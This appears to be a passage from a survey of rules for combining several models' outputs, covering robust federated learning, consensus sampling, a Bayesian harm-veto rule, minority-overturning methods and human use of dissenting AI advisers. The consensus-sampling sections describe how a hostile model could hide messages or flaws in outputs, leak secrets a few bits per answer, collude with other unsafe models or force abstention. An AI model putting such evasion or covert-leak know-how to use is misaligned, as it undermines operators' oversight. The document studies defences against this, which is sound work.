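Krum's guarantee assumes that honest clients draw their data from the same source, so their updates cluster together. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, tested the case where this assumption is false and no client is hostile. Twenty clients trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, some of which were much rarer than others. The clients had similar mixes of digits in one version of the experiment and different digits in the other.

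| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, different data | Different data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Median of each weight | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

With different data, models trained using Krum or the median learned only the two or three most common digits. The accuracy figures understate this failure because the missed digits are also rare in the test set.

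Karimireddy and colleagues propose *bucketing*, which sorts the updates into random groups and averages each group before applying the robust rule. The group averages resemble one another more than the original updates do, so the rule is less likely to ignore the same clients every time. But one hostile client can spoil a whole group. If 20 clients are grouped in pairs and four are hostile, they can spoil four of the ten groups, which raises the hostile share of the rule's inputs from 20% to 40%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) notes that random grouping cannot guarantee more similar updates in every round. It reports smaller errors when the server instead mixed each update with its nearest neighbours. According to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), both methods require extra computation and can reduce the number of hostile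 clients a rule tolerates.

*Clipping* limits every client's influence without excluding anyone. The server starts from a guess at the right update, and each client can move the result away from that guess by at most a fixed limit divided by the number of clients. In the seven-client example, a guess of 1 and a limit of 1 give a result of 1.31. The two unusual clients still affect the result, but much less than they affect the plain mean. Someone has to choose the limit, and the right choice depends on how much honest clients differ.

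No rule can avoid the conflict entirely. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for any training method there are cases in which the error is at least proportional to

share of hostile clients × variance of the honest clients' updates

More training does not reduce this error. It disappears if nobody is hostile or if all honest clients agree, and it is largest when honest clients have the most to learn from one another. The proof allows an exception when a model is large enough to fit every client's data at once, because honest updates then become more alike as training proceeds and hostile ones become easier to recognise.

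### Who gets rejected

When developers give more weight to clients that the current model serves badly, those clients send large updates. A filter that rejects large updates then discards updates from the people the weighting was meant to help.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measured how often such filters reject honest and hostile updates on three image tasks and one news-sorting task. A filter based on size rejected between 22% and 36% of honest updates from the worst-served fifth of clients, and between 61% and 69% of hostile updates. Their own method rejected at most 9.7% of the honest updates and at least 85.7% of the hostile ones. It gives the server evidence besides the updates themselves, a small set of trusted, labelled examples, to check whether an update could have come from some mixture of the known classes, however unusual. A client whose data belong to a class missing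 from the trusted set would presumably still look hostile.

Under one type of attack on the news task, the method rejected 68% of the honest updates from the worst-served clients.

Overestimating the number of hostile clients can also reduce the influence of honest ones. In one test, Sun and colleagues configured the method for four hostile clients and then reduced the real number from four to none. The method rejected honest clients in their place, and the share of honest influence that survived fell from 84% to 61%. The model's overall accuracy stayed about the same. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists reputation, payments and access to later projects among the things a wrongly rejected client can lose.

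### Consensus sampling

This problem is harder with generative models, because a hostile model might hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture or a security flaw in a long program, and in some cases no inspection of the output can reveal it. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) therefore compare the probabilities that several models give to an output, without judging its content.

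Their algorithm uses three numbers:

- k is the number of models.
- s is the number of models that the operator assumes are safe, without knowing which ones they are.
- R is the maximum number of attempts. More attempts mean fewer abstentions but more risk.

Each attempt has three steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it generate an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have generated exactly this output.
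3. Accept the output with probability

acceptance probability = mean of the s smallest probabilities / mean of all k probabilities

If the algorithm accepts the output, it returns it and stops. After R failures it abstains.

The table shows the acceptance step for three models.

| Probabilities given to the output | Situation | Accepted if s = 1 | Accepted if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010, 0.012, 0.011 | All three agree | 91% | 95% |
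| 0.010, 0.012, 0.0001 | One model objects | 1% | 69% |
| 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.03 | One model proposes | 1% | 1% |

In the second row with s = 2, the mean of the two smallest probabilities is 0.00505 and the mean of all three is 0.00737, which gives 69%. In the third row, the same two means are 0.0001 and 0.0101, which gives 1%. The rule therefore stops a lone proposer under either setting, but a lone objector has a near-veto only if s = 1.

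A low probability is weak evidence that an output is dangerous, because a model may also assign a low probability to a safe output whose wording it would be unlikely to produce.

### Why the risk is limited

The guarantee of consensus sampling follows from a short calculation. In any attempt, the chance of generating a particular output is the mean of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability cancels that mean, so

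chance of returning the output in one attempt = mean of its s smallest probabilities

The mean of the s smallest probabilities cannot exceed the mean over any other group of s models, including the s safest ones. This holds for every unsafe output, so adding them up shows that the chance of returning something unsafe in one attempt is at most the average risk of the s safest models. With up to R attempts,

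risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

If two of three models each give an unsafe answer once in a million times, then with s = 2 and R = 10 the combined risk is at most 1 in 100,000, whatever the third model does. The argument works for any set of outputs, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other method can have both a lower abstention rate and a lower worst-case risk.

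The same argument limits how much information a hostile model can leak. Its influence on one answer amounts to choosing among R + 1 possibilities, which conveys at most log₂(R + 1) bits. When R = 3, the limit is two bits per answer, while a 20-digit card number takes 67 bits. An attacker could still collect a secret over many answers.

The guarantee does not protect a lone honest model from an unsafe majority. Suppose two models share a flaw and give an unsafe answer half the time, while the third never does. With s = 2, the average risk of the two safest models is 25%, so the bound is useless. With s = 1, the bound is zero, because the one safe model rules out every unsafe answer. But then a hostile model can also rule out every answer and force the system to abstain. The operator has to choose which failure to risk when setting s, before knowing whether a dissenting model will be honest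 or hostile.

Kalai and colleagues accept that the rule may discard the best answer, since "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one". They expect the rule to work better against faults planted in a few models than against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training), because some jailbreaks work on many models at once.

### How often the models overlap

The guarantee limits only the risk, and an algorithm that always abstains has no risk. How often consensus sampling gives an answer depends on the *overlap* between the safe models:

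overlap = sum, over all possible outputs, of the smallest probability that any safe model gives

Overlap ranges from 0, for models that never produce the same output, to 1, for identical models. If a majority of the models are safe, the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most (1 − overlap/s)^R. With three models, s = 2 and an overlap of 0.2, this maximum is 0.9^R, which is 35% after 10 attempts and 1% after 44. But allowing 44 attempts also raises the limit on risk to 44 times the safe models' average risk.

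Lack of overlap is a serious obstacle for long texts. Two harmless models may have different habits of wording and punctuation, and these differences accumulate until the models almost never give similar probabilities to the same page. Kalai and colleagues suggest designing systems to increase overlap. For example, several large models could each write a short hint for the same small, trusted model, which then writes the answer.

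Short answers are much easier to handle. Suppose three models give firm verdicts on an action, two for "allow" and one for "block". With s = 2, each attempt returns "allow" with probability one half and never returns "block", so the algorithm follows the majority unless it abstains, which happens with probability 0.5^R. With s = 1, neither verdict can be returned, so the algorithm always abstains. If the operator treats abstention as a reason to stop, s = 1 works like the single veto in a panel of judges, while s = 2 usually lets the majority overrule the warning.

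Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on pictures generated from 30 prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of an image model, and the third hid a 20-digit number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number one time in three, but consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts when allowed one attempt, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

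With 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%. The two ordinary sources were also the same model, so they overlapped completely. The formula then predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 13% and 6%, roughly what the experiment found. The test confirms that the mechanism works, but it does not measure how often independently trained models would agree.

### A version that never abstains

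*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that a system that often abstains is not very useful, and proposes *Reliable Consensus Sampling*. This version stores every rejected output. If all R attempts fail, it keeps the s stored outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities, or all of them if there are fewer than s. It then returns the one whose k − s largest probabilities have the highest sum.

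The limit on risk then gains an extra term:

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models + (chance that all R attempts fail) × (risk of the fallback)

The extra term is small if the models overlap a lot. If they hardly overlap, nearly every answer comes from the fallback and the limit is not very informative.

The fallback can also return an output that is likely under only one model. Suppose the algorithm made two attempts with s = 2 and rejected the outputs in the second and third rows of the table above. The fallback compares their largest probabilities, 0.012 and 0.03, and returns the output that is likely under only one model, which consensus sampling would have accepted 1% of the time. With more attempts, a better candidate would usually replace it.

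The paper compared the methods in simulations, in which the unsafe models' probabilities were altered versions of the safe models'. Subtracting the reported rates from 100% gives the share of answers that came from unsafe models:

| Outcome | Consensus sampling | Reliable version | Consensus sampling, unsafe models collude | Reliable version, unsafe models collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a safe model | 20% | 83% | 1% | 68% |
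| Answer from an unsafe model | 8% | 17% | 16% | 32% |
| No answer | 72% | 0% | 83% | 0% |

The reliable version gave far more answers from safe models, and a larger share of its answers came from them. But the number of answers from unsafe models also doubled. This trade is worthwhile if failing to answer would cause serious problems, but not if a single unsafe answer could be catastrophic. The figures don't measure harm directly, because they only count answers by which model wrote them, and an unsafe model can write a harmless answer.

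Both versions need the exact probability that every model gives to every candidate, and many commercial services do not provide this.

### Rejecting what any plausible hypothesis calls harmful

Consensus sampling protects against a bad proposal but gives a lone objector little power unless s = 1. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct, although nobody knows which. If the correct member is in the minority, a vote or an average can approve a harmful action. Using the committee's highest estimate of harm avoids this, much as taking the minimum over several reward models lets one low score determine the result.

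Letting every conceivable theory object would block everything, so the rule listens only to plausible ones. It has three steps:

1. Use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each hypothesis is, given the observations so far, and rank the hypotheses from most to least probable.
2. Keep each hypothesis whose probability is at least α times the total probability of itself and all those ranked above it.
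3. Reject the action if any hypothesis that remains puts the probability of harm above a chosen limit.

Suppose four hypotheses have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 7% and 3%. The chance of harm is 0.1% under each of the first three and 50% under the last. The weighted average is 1.6%, so an operator with a limit of 2% would allow the action. With α = 0.05, the rule drops the last hypothesis and also allows the action, but with α = 0.02, it keeps that hypothesis and rejects the action.

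Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, with probability at least 1 − δ the rule never underestimates the true risk at any step, even if the data change over time. The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be on the list with a prior above zero.

### How cautious is too cautious

The guarantee only rules out underestimating harm. A rule that rejected every action would satisfy it, so Bengio and colleagues also measured how much the rule restricts an agent.

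In their test, an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown rewards, and 1,024 hypotheses about those rewards were equally likely. A reward above a certain limit caused an "explosion" that ended the episode, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 choices for each setting.

When α was close to zero, the rule rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a rule that used the weighted average of the hypotheses, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The averaging rule also prevented explosions when its limit on harm was strict enough. In this test, the cautious rule did not clearly improve on averaging.

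The settings that the guarantee covers are also the most restrictive. For the guarantee to hold with 90% probability, α must be below 0.1/1,024, or about 0.0001. At that setting, all 1,024 hypotheses start out plausible, so any one of them can block an action. If the rule blocks all ten actions, the run ends, and the agent never makes the observations that might have refuted the alarming hypotheses.

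As with a single veto, every added hypothesis is another possible source of false alarms. More data usually removes wrong hypotheses, but it can't remove one that fits everything observed so far and differs from the truth only about an untried action. Bengio and colleagues list how to limit this overcaution as an open problem. A mentor might help by demonstrating harmless actions, which would give the agent evidence without requiring it to take the risk.

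The same property gives the rule its strength. Suppose one hypothesis predicts whether harm occurs and another predicts only whether the system records it. As long as the recording works, the two fit the data equally well, and with a small enough α the rule keeps both. It can then reject an action that would disable the recording, even if no such action has ever been taken.

An operator could apply the same rule to a panel by treating each model as a hypothesis and weighting it by how well it has predicted past events. A model with a poor record would then lose its veto, whereas it would keep it under a plain veto rule or consensus sampling. A patient attacker could still keep its veto by predicting well.

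## Rules that weigh or report dissent

A rule that only counts votes treats every dissenting answer alike. Other rules decide whether a dissenting answer should win by using further evidence, such as the reasoning behind it or the number of votes it was expected to get. A system can also leave that decision to a person if its output shows the dissent.

### The surprisingly popular rule

In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule for finding a correct answer that most of a crowd rejects. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than the crowd predicted.

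Suppose 100 people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 65 say yes and 35 say no. Those who say yes see no reason for doubt and predict that 10% will say no. Those who say no know that the mistake is common, so they predict 20%. The average prediction for "no" is 0.65 × 10% + 0.35 × 20% = 13.5%. The actual share is higher, at 35%, so the rule picks "no".

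The rule works because people who know the right answer often also know the popular wrong one, while the others don't know the right one. According to Ai and colleagues, Prelec and his co-authors showed that the rule always finds the right answer in an infinitely large crowd of similar members.

In a small panel, the rule can fail by chance. Suppose the ten sensitive detectors from the second section, which catch 90% of dangers and raise false alarms 10% of the time, predict one another as well as possible. If two of them raise the alarm, the actual share of alarms is 20% and the average predicted share is 11.4%, so the rule picks "danger". But two or more false alarms occur in 26% of safe cases, and the ideal rule for this panel requires six alarms. With the ten insensitive detectors, one alarm is enough for the rule to pick "danger", because the average predicted share is only 1.5%. That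 happens to be the right choice, but the rule ignores how harmful each kind of error is.

### Weights without an answer key

Ai and colleagues adapted the rule to language models. They measured how often each model chooses an option when another model gives a particular answer, then used these frequencies to calculate each option's expected number of votes, instead of asking the models for predictions.

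This version did worse than majority voting, with 79.9% accuracy against 85.1% in a simulation with two options and four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. Ai and colleagues think language models have weaker systematic biases than human crowds, which leaves the rule less to correct. Their proof also assumes that the models err independently and do no worse than guessing, which largely excludes the shared misconceptions the rule was designed for.

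Their alternative, *Inverse Surprising Popularity*, calculates the expected votes as if every other model had given a different answer. Suppose two models are always right and two guess between two options. If both guessers choose the wrong option, the vote is tied at two each. The original rule expects 2.33 votes for the right answer, because the two reliable models always agree, so the two it received fall short and the wrong answer wins. The inverse rule expects 1.67 votes for the right answer, so the two it received exceed the expectation and the right answer wins. In the simulation, this rule reached 90.5%.

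*Optimal Weight*, their other method, is a weighted vote. For a question with K options, a model that is right with probability x gets the weight

weight = ln((K − 1) × x / (1 − x))

With two options, this is Nitzan and Paroush's weight. With more options, agreement counts for more, because models that err independently rarely pick the same wrong answer. A model that is right 90% of the time outvotes two models that are right 65% of the time on a yes-or-no question, but not on a question with four options.

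The formula requires each model's accuracy. When nobody has an answer key, Ai and colleagues estimate it from how often the models agree, or by treating the inverse rule's answers as correct. They tested both methods with four models from 2024:

| Task | Majority vote | Inverse rule | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two answers people prefer | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
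| General knowledge (MMLU) | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Which mothers will leave a health programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains are small but consistent. They are larger on MMLU questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option. On those questions, majority voting was right 17.2% of the time, compared with 24.8% when using the estimated weights.

Both infer a model's reliability from its agreement with other models, as do the methods in the second section that estimate error rates without true answers. Both are therefore likely to undervalue a model that detects dangers the others miss.

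### Learning when to overturn a majority

*Minority Sentinel* tests whether the course of a debate can be used to tell which side is right. Three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, answered 1,754 questions from six standard tests. They first answered alone, then debated for two rounds, and had to state whether they had changed their answers and why.

The final vote split two to one on 686 questions, or 39.1%. The minority was right in 175 of these splits, or 25.5%. Majority voting was right on 74.3% of all questions, and always choosing the correct side of a split would have raised this to 84.3%.

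The researchers trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to decide when to follow the minority. Its 22 inputs include whether the dissenter kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments, and how often other models endorsed its reasoning. GPT-4o supplied eight of the inputs by rating the arguments without access to the correct answer. For comparison, the researchers also had GPT-4o read each debate and pick the winner itself.

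| Rule for the 686 splits | Correct minorities followed | Wrong reversals | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the majority | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follow the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Trained classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The judge's decisions were informative, but its reversals were still wrong more often than right. It followed 40% of the correct minorities and 18% of the others, so its decisions to overturn the majority had a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. The other minorities outnumbered the correct ones 2.9 to one, so the ratio had to exceed 2.9 for a reversal to be more likely right than wrong. The classifier's ratio was about 13 because it intervened only when the evidence was unusually clear.

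The 1.7-point gain is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose a separate decision threshold for each test using the same predictions they then scored. The best single threshold for all six tests, also chosen in hindsight, gave a gain of 1.1 points.

The classifier worked best on school mathematics, where a dissenter can point to a particular arithmetic error. It followed 11 of 16 correct minorities there and made no wrong reversals. On common-sense questions, where several answers may sound plausible, it followed only 3 of 54 correct minorities.

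Six of the nine wrong reversals favoured GPT-4o-mini, which was instructed to be a rigorous auditor and resist conformity. A model's refusal to change its answer is weaker evidence that the answer is right when the model has been instructed to stand firm.

### Training a model to reconcile answers

Zhao and colleagues, whose measurements of majority voting appear in the first section, trained a small language model to read eight attempts at a mathematics problem and write its own solution. The model could adopt one of the attempts, correct a mistake or combine steps from several. During training, it received a reward only if its final answer was correct.

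On the easier of the two competitions discussed earlier, this aggregator scored 70.7%, compared with 67.9% for majority voting. On the harder one, it scored 32.1%, compared with 26.7%. The same model without the extra training scored 63.6% and 27.9%. Choosing the attempt rated highest by a 72-billion-parameter reward model was less accurate than majority voting on both.

Accuracy depended on the mix of training examples. When Zhao and colleagues trained only on sets of attempts in which the majority was wrong, accuracy on the easier competition was 64.2%, below that of a simple vote. When they trained on every set, most of which had a correct majority, it was 66.2%. The best results came from training on all the sets with a wrong majority and a smaller number with a correct one.

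The aggregator beat majority voting by the most when the most common answer had few votes. When most attempts agreed, it did about as well as majority voting. Training it also requires problems whose answers a program can check, and these are scarce for rare dangers.

### Passing votes to similar reasoners

Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, use no training and no answer key. They had a small model answer each question 128 times and divided the answers into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer, but keeps only part of its vote:

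1. The more the eight answers agree, the larger the part that the group keeps.
2. The group passes the rest to other groups, with more going to those whose written reasoning resembles its own.
3. Those groups keep part of what they receive and pass on the rest in the same way, until every vote has settled on an answer.

On one philosophy question, ten groups reached the wrong answer by unrelated arguments, and six reached the right answer by similar ones. The ten groups passed 53% of their delegated votes to the six, although the six made up only 40% of the other groups each could choose from. The right answer won by 8.9 votes to 7.1.

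Sakai and colleagues derive a condition for such reversals. Let d be the part of its vote that a typical group in a camp passes on, divided by the part it keeps, and let c be the share of the passed votes that goes to the other camp. With n groups, the minority wins if

n × (d × c for the majority − d × c for the minority) > majority's lead in votes

In the philosophy example, the left side is 16 × (2.49 × 0.534 − 2.06 × 0.481), or 5.4, which exceeds the majority's lead of 4. The condition simplifies the real process by treating all groups in a camp as identical, but it predicted the winner on 96.5% of the contested questions checked.

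A lone dissenter has almost no chance under this rule. Against 15 other groups, it trails by 14. If those groups spread their delegated votes evenly, they would have to delegate about 93% of their votes before the dissenter could win.

On 12,032 difficult multiple-choice questions, delegation raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. On the 8,099 questions where no answer received 12 or more of the 16 votes, it raised accuracy from 28.0% to 30.2%. Delegation was right and the majority wrong on 366 of these questions, and the reverse happened on 185.

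Several attempts to improve the rule failed. Sakai and colleagues asked the model to rate how likely its answers were to be true, and the quarter of groups with the highest ratings were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all groups. None of the 20 ways they tried of giving more weight to apparently better groups helped. On some questions, the groups with the wrong answer were more consistent than those with the right one, so the rule favoured the wrong answer. In a pilot with 100 questions, no automatic method for detecting such cases did better than applying the normal rule to every question. These results come from one model with 1.7 billion parameters and settings that made its answers unusually random, so a stronger model might rate its answers more accurately.

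### Why most correct minorities still lose

The table compares each method with a perfect chooser, which is right whenever at least one candidate answer is correct.

| Method | Majority vote | With the method | Perfect chooser | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Minority Sentinel* | 74.3% | 76.0% | 84.3% | 17% |
| Trained aggregator, easier competition | 67.9% | 70.7% | 76.5% | 32% |
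| Trained aggregator, harder competition | 26.7% | 32.1% | 44.3% | 30% |
| Delegation, contested questions | 28.0% | 30.2% | 33.9% | 38% |

Most of the gap remains because wrong minorities usually outnumber correct ones and can look like them. In six of the classifier's nine wrong reversals, the mistaken dissenter behaved as correct dissenters typically do, for example by holding its position or offering apparently independent arguments. A rule cautious enough to avoid such errors also has to ignore most of the correct minorities.

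How cautious a rule should be depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and these tests treat all errors as equally bad. Suppose the minority answers in the 686 splits had all been warnings, and a miss were five times as bad as a false alarm. Always following the minority would then have done the least harm, even though it lowers accuracy by 19 points. A classifier tuned for accuracy therefore needs a different threshold before it is suitable for a safety panel.

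### Leaving the dissent in the output

A rule that cannot separate correct dissents from incorrect ones can still report them. The simplest way is to attach a disagreement score, such as the entropy measure described earlier or the vote margin. Readers can use the score to judge when to be careful, but it doesn't show what the dissenter found.

Several products now provide something like a written minority report. Microsoft's Council, described in the first section and offered through an early-access programme, keeps the models' full reports alongside its summary, so readers can check the summary against them. The summary also lists each model's unique contributions. *The Star Chamber*, a tool described on Mozilla.ai's blog, sorts code-review comments by whether the models agree, disagree or raise a unique point. A separate category for unique points is useful for warnings, because a danger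 that only one model noticed may not contradict anything the others wrote.

Perplexity's version sends a question to three models. According to AINews' *Perplexity launches Model Council to cross validate AI answers across top models*, another model then resolves discrepancies "where possible" and writes one answer that shows where the three differ. That model does much the same job as the GPT-4o judge in *Minority Sentinel*, so it could resolve some disagreements wrongly before the reader sees them.

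A system can also abstain when the margin is small, as consensus sampling does when its models overlap too little. Suppose 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right on 93.8% of questions. If they abstain whenever the margin is two votes or fewer, they leave 21% of questions unanswered and are right on 99% of the rest. But a margin rule would miss a lone warning, because a vote of 13 to 1 has a large margin and the system would still answer.

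### Disagreement is normal in good panels

The obvious alternative is to show every disagreement to a person. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, explain why this becomes impractical as panels grow. They consider K independent advisers who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p. They call a split *visible dissent* if each side has at least two votes, and its probability is

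P(visible dissent) = 1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)

The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. Both shrink towards zero as more advisers are added, so visible dissent becomes nearly certain even as the majority becomes more reliable. The table shows this for advisers who are right 90% of the time.

| Advisers | Majority right | Any dissent | Visible dissent |
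|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.1% | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 26% |
| 20 | over 99.999% | 88% | 61% |

With 20 advisers, a system that reported every dissent would do so on 88% of questions, and the majority would be right on almost all of them. When advisers are less accurate, disagreement becomes common in even smaller panels. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, a panel of 14 is visibly split at least as often as its majority is right. If each is right at least 80% of the time, a panel of any size is visibly split less often than its majority is right.

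Real models share errors, which tends to reduce splits, but they still disagree often. Ai and colleagues' four models disagreed on 31% to 52% of questions. In *Minority Sentinel*, a person reviewing every split would have read 686 debates to find the 175 in which the minority was correct.

Sasahara and colleagues assume that more dissent demands more effort from readers and lowers their trust, but they leave this for experiments to test. They suggest telling readers how much disagreement to expect and showing the vote margin, which indicates how reliable the majority is. In the panel of 14, the majority's chance of being right falls from 93.8% to 84.5% when the vote is 8 to 6. They also recommend keeping a minority answer visible if it points to a serious risk, even when the system presents a single reconciled answer. An operator could likewise escalate to a person only the dissents that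 warn of serious harm.

### Whether people act on visible dissent

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied how 348 people in an online experiment used advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They made a first prediction, read each adviser's prediction and reasons, and then made a final prediction. Every adviser was right 70% of the time.

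People acted differently when they could see dissent. The table covers panels of three advisers in cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's. The ranges span the three tasks.

| Participant's response | Unanimous panel | Two against one |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a majority that was right | 54–90% | 31–46% |
| Kept a correct answer against a majority that was wrong | 21–42% | 60–75% |

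A single dissenter made people much less likely to follow a wrong majority, but also less likely to follow a correct one. Part of the difference may come from case difficulty, because the researchers did not randomly assign when advisers disagreed, and advisers may disagree more often on harder cases.

People made better decisions with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks, but five advisers brought no significant improvement over one on any task. With five advisers, accuracy improved after a four-to-one vote but not after a three-to-two vote, and some participants found disagreement confusing. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest laying out the advisers' reasons so that people can compare them easily, and highlighting minority views to prompt reflection.

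The participants could only choose between two answers. In a working safety system, a person who sees a lone warning can also open the log or rerun the test, and the experiment did not measure how often people would do so.
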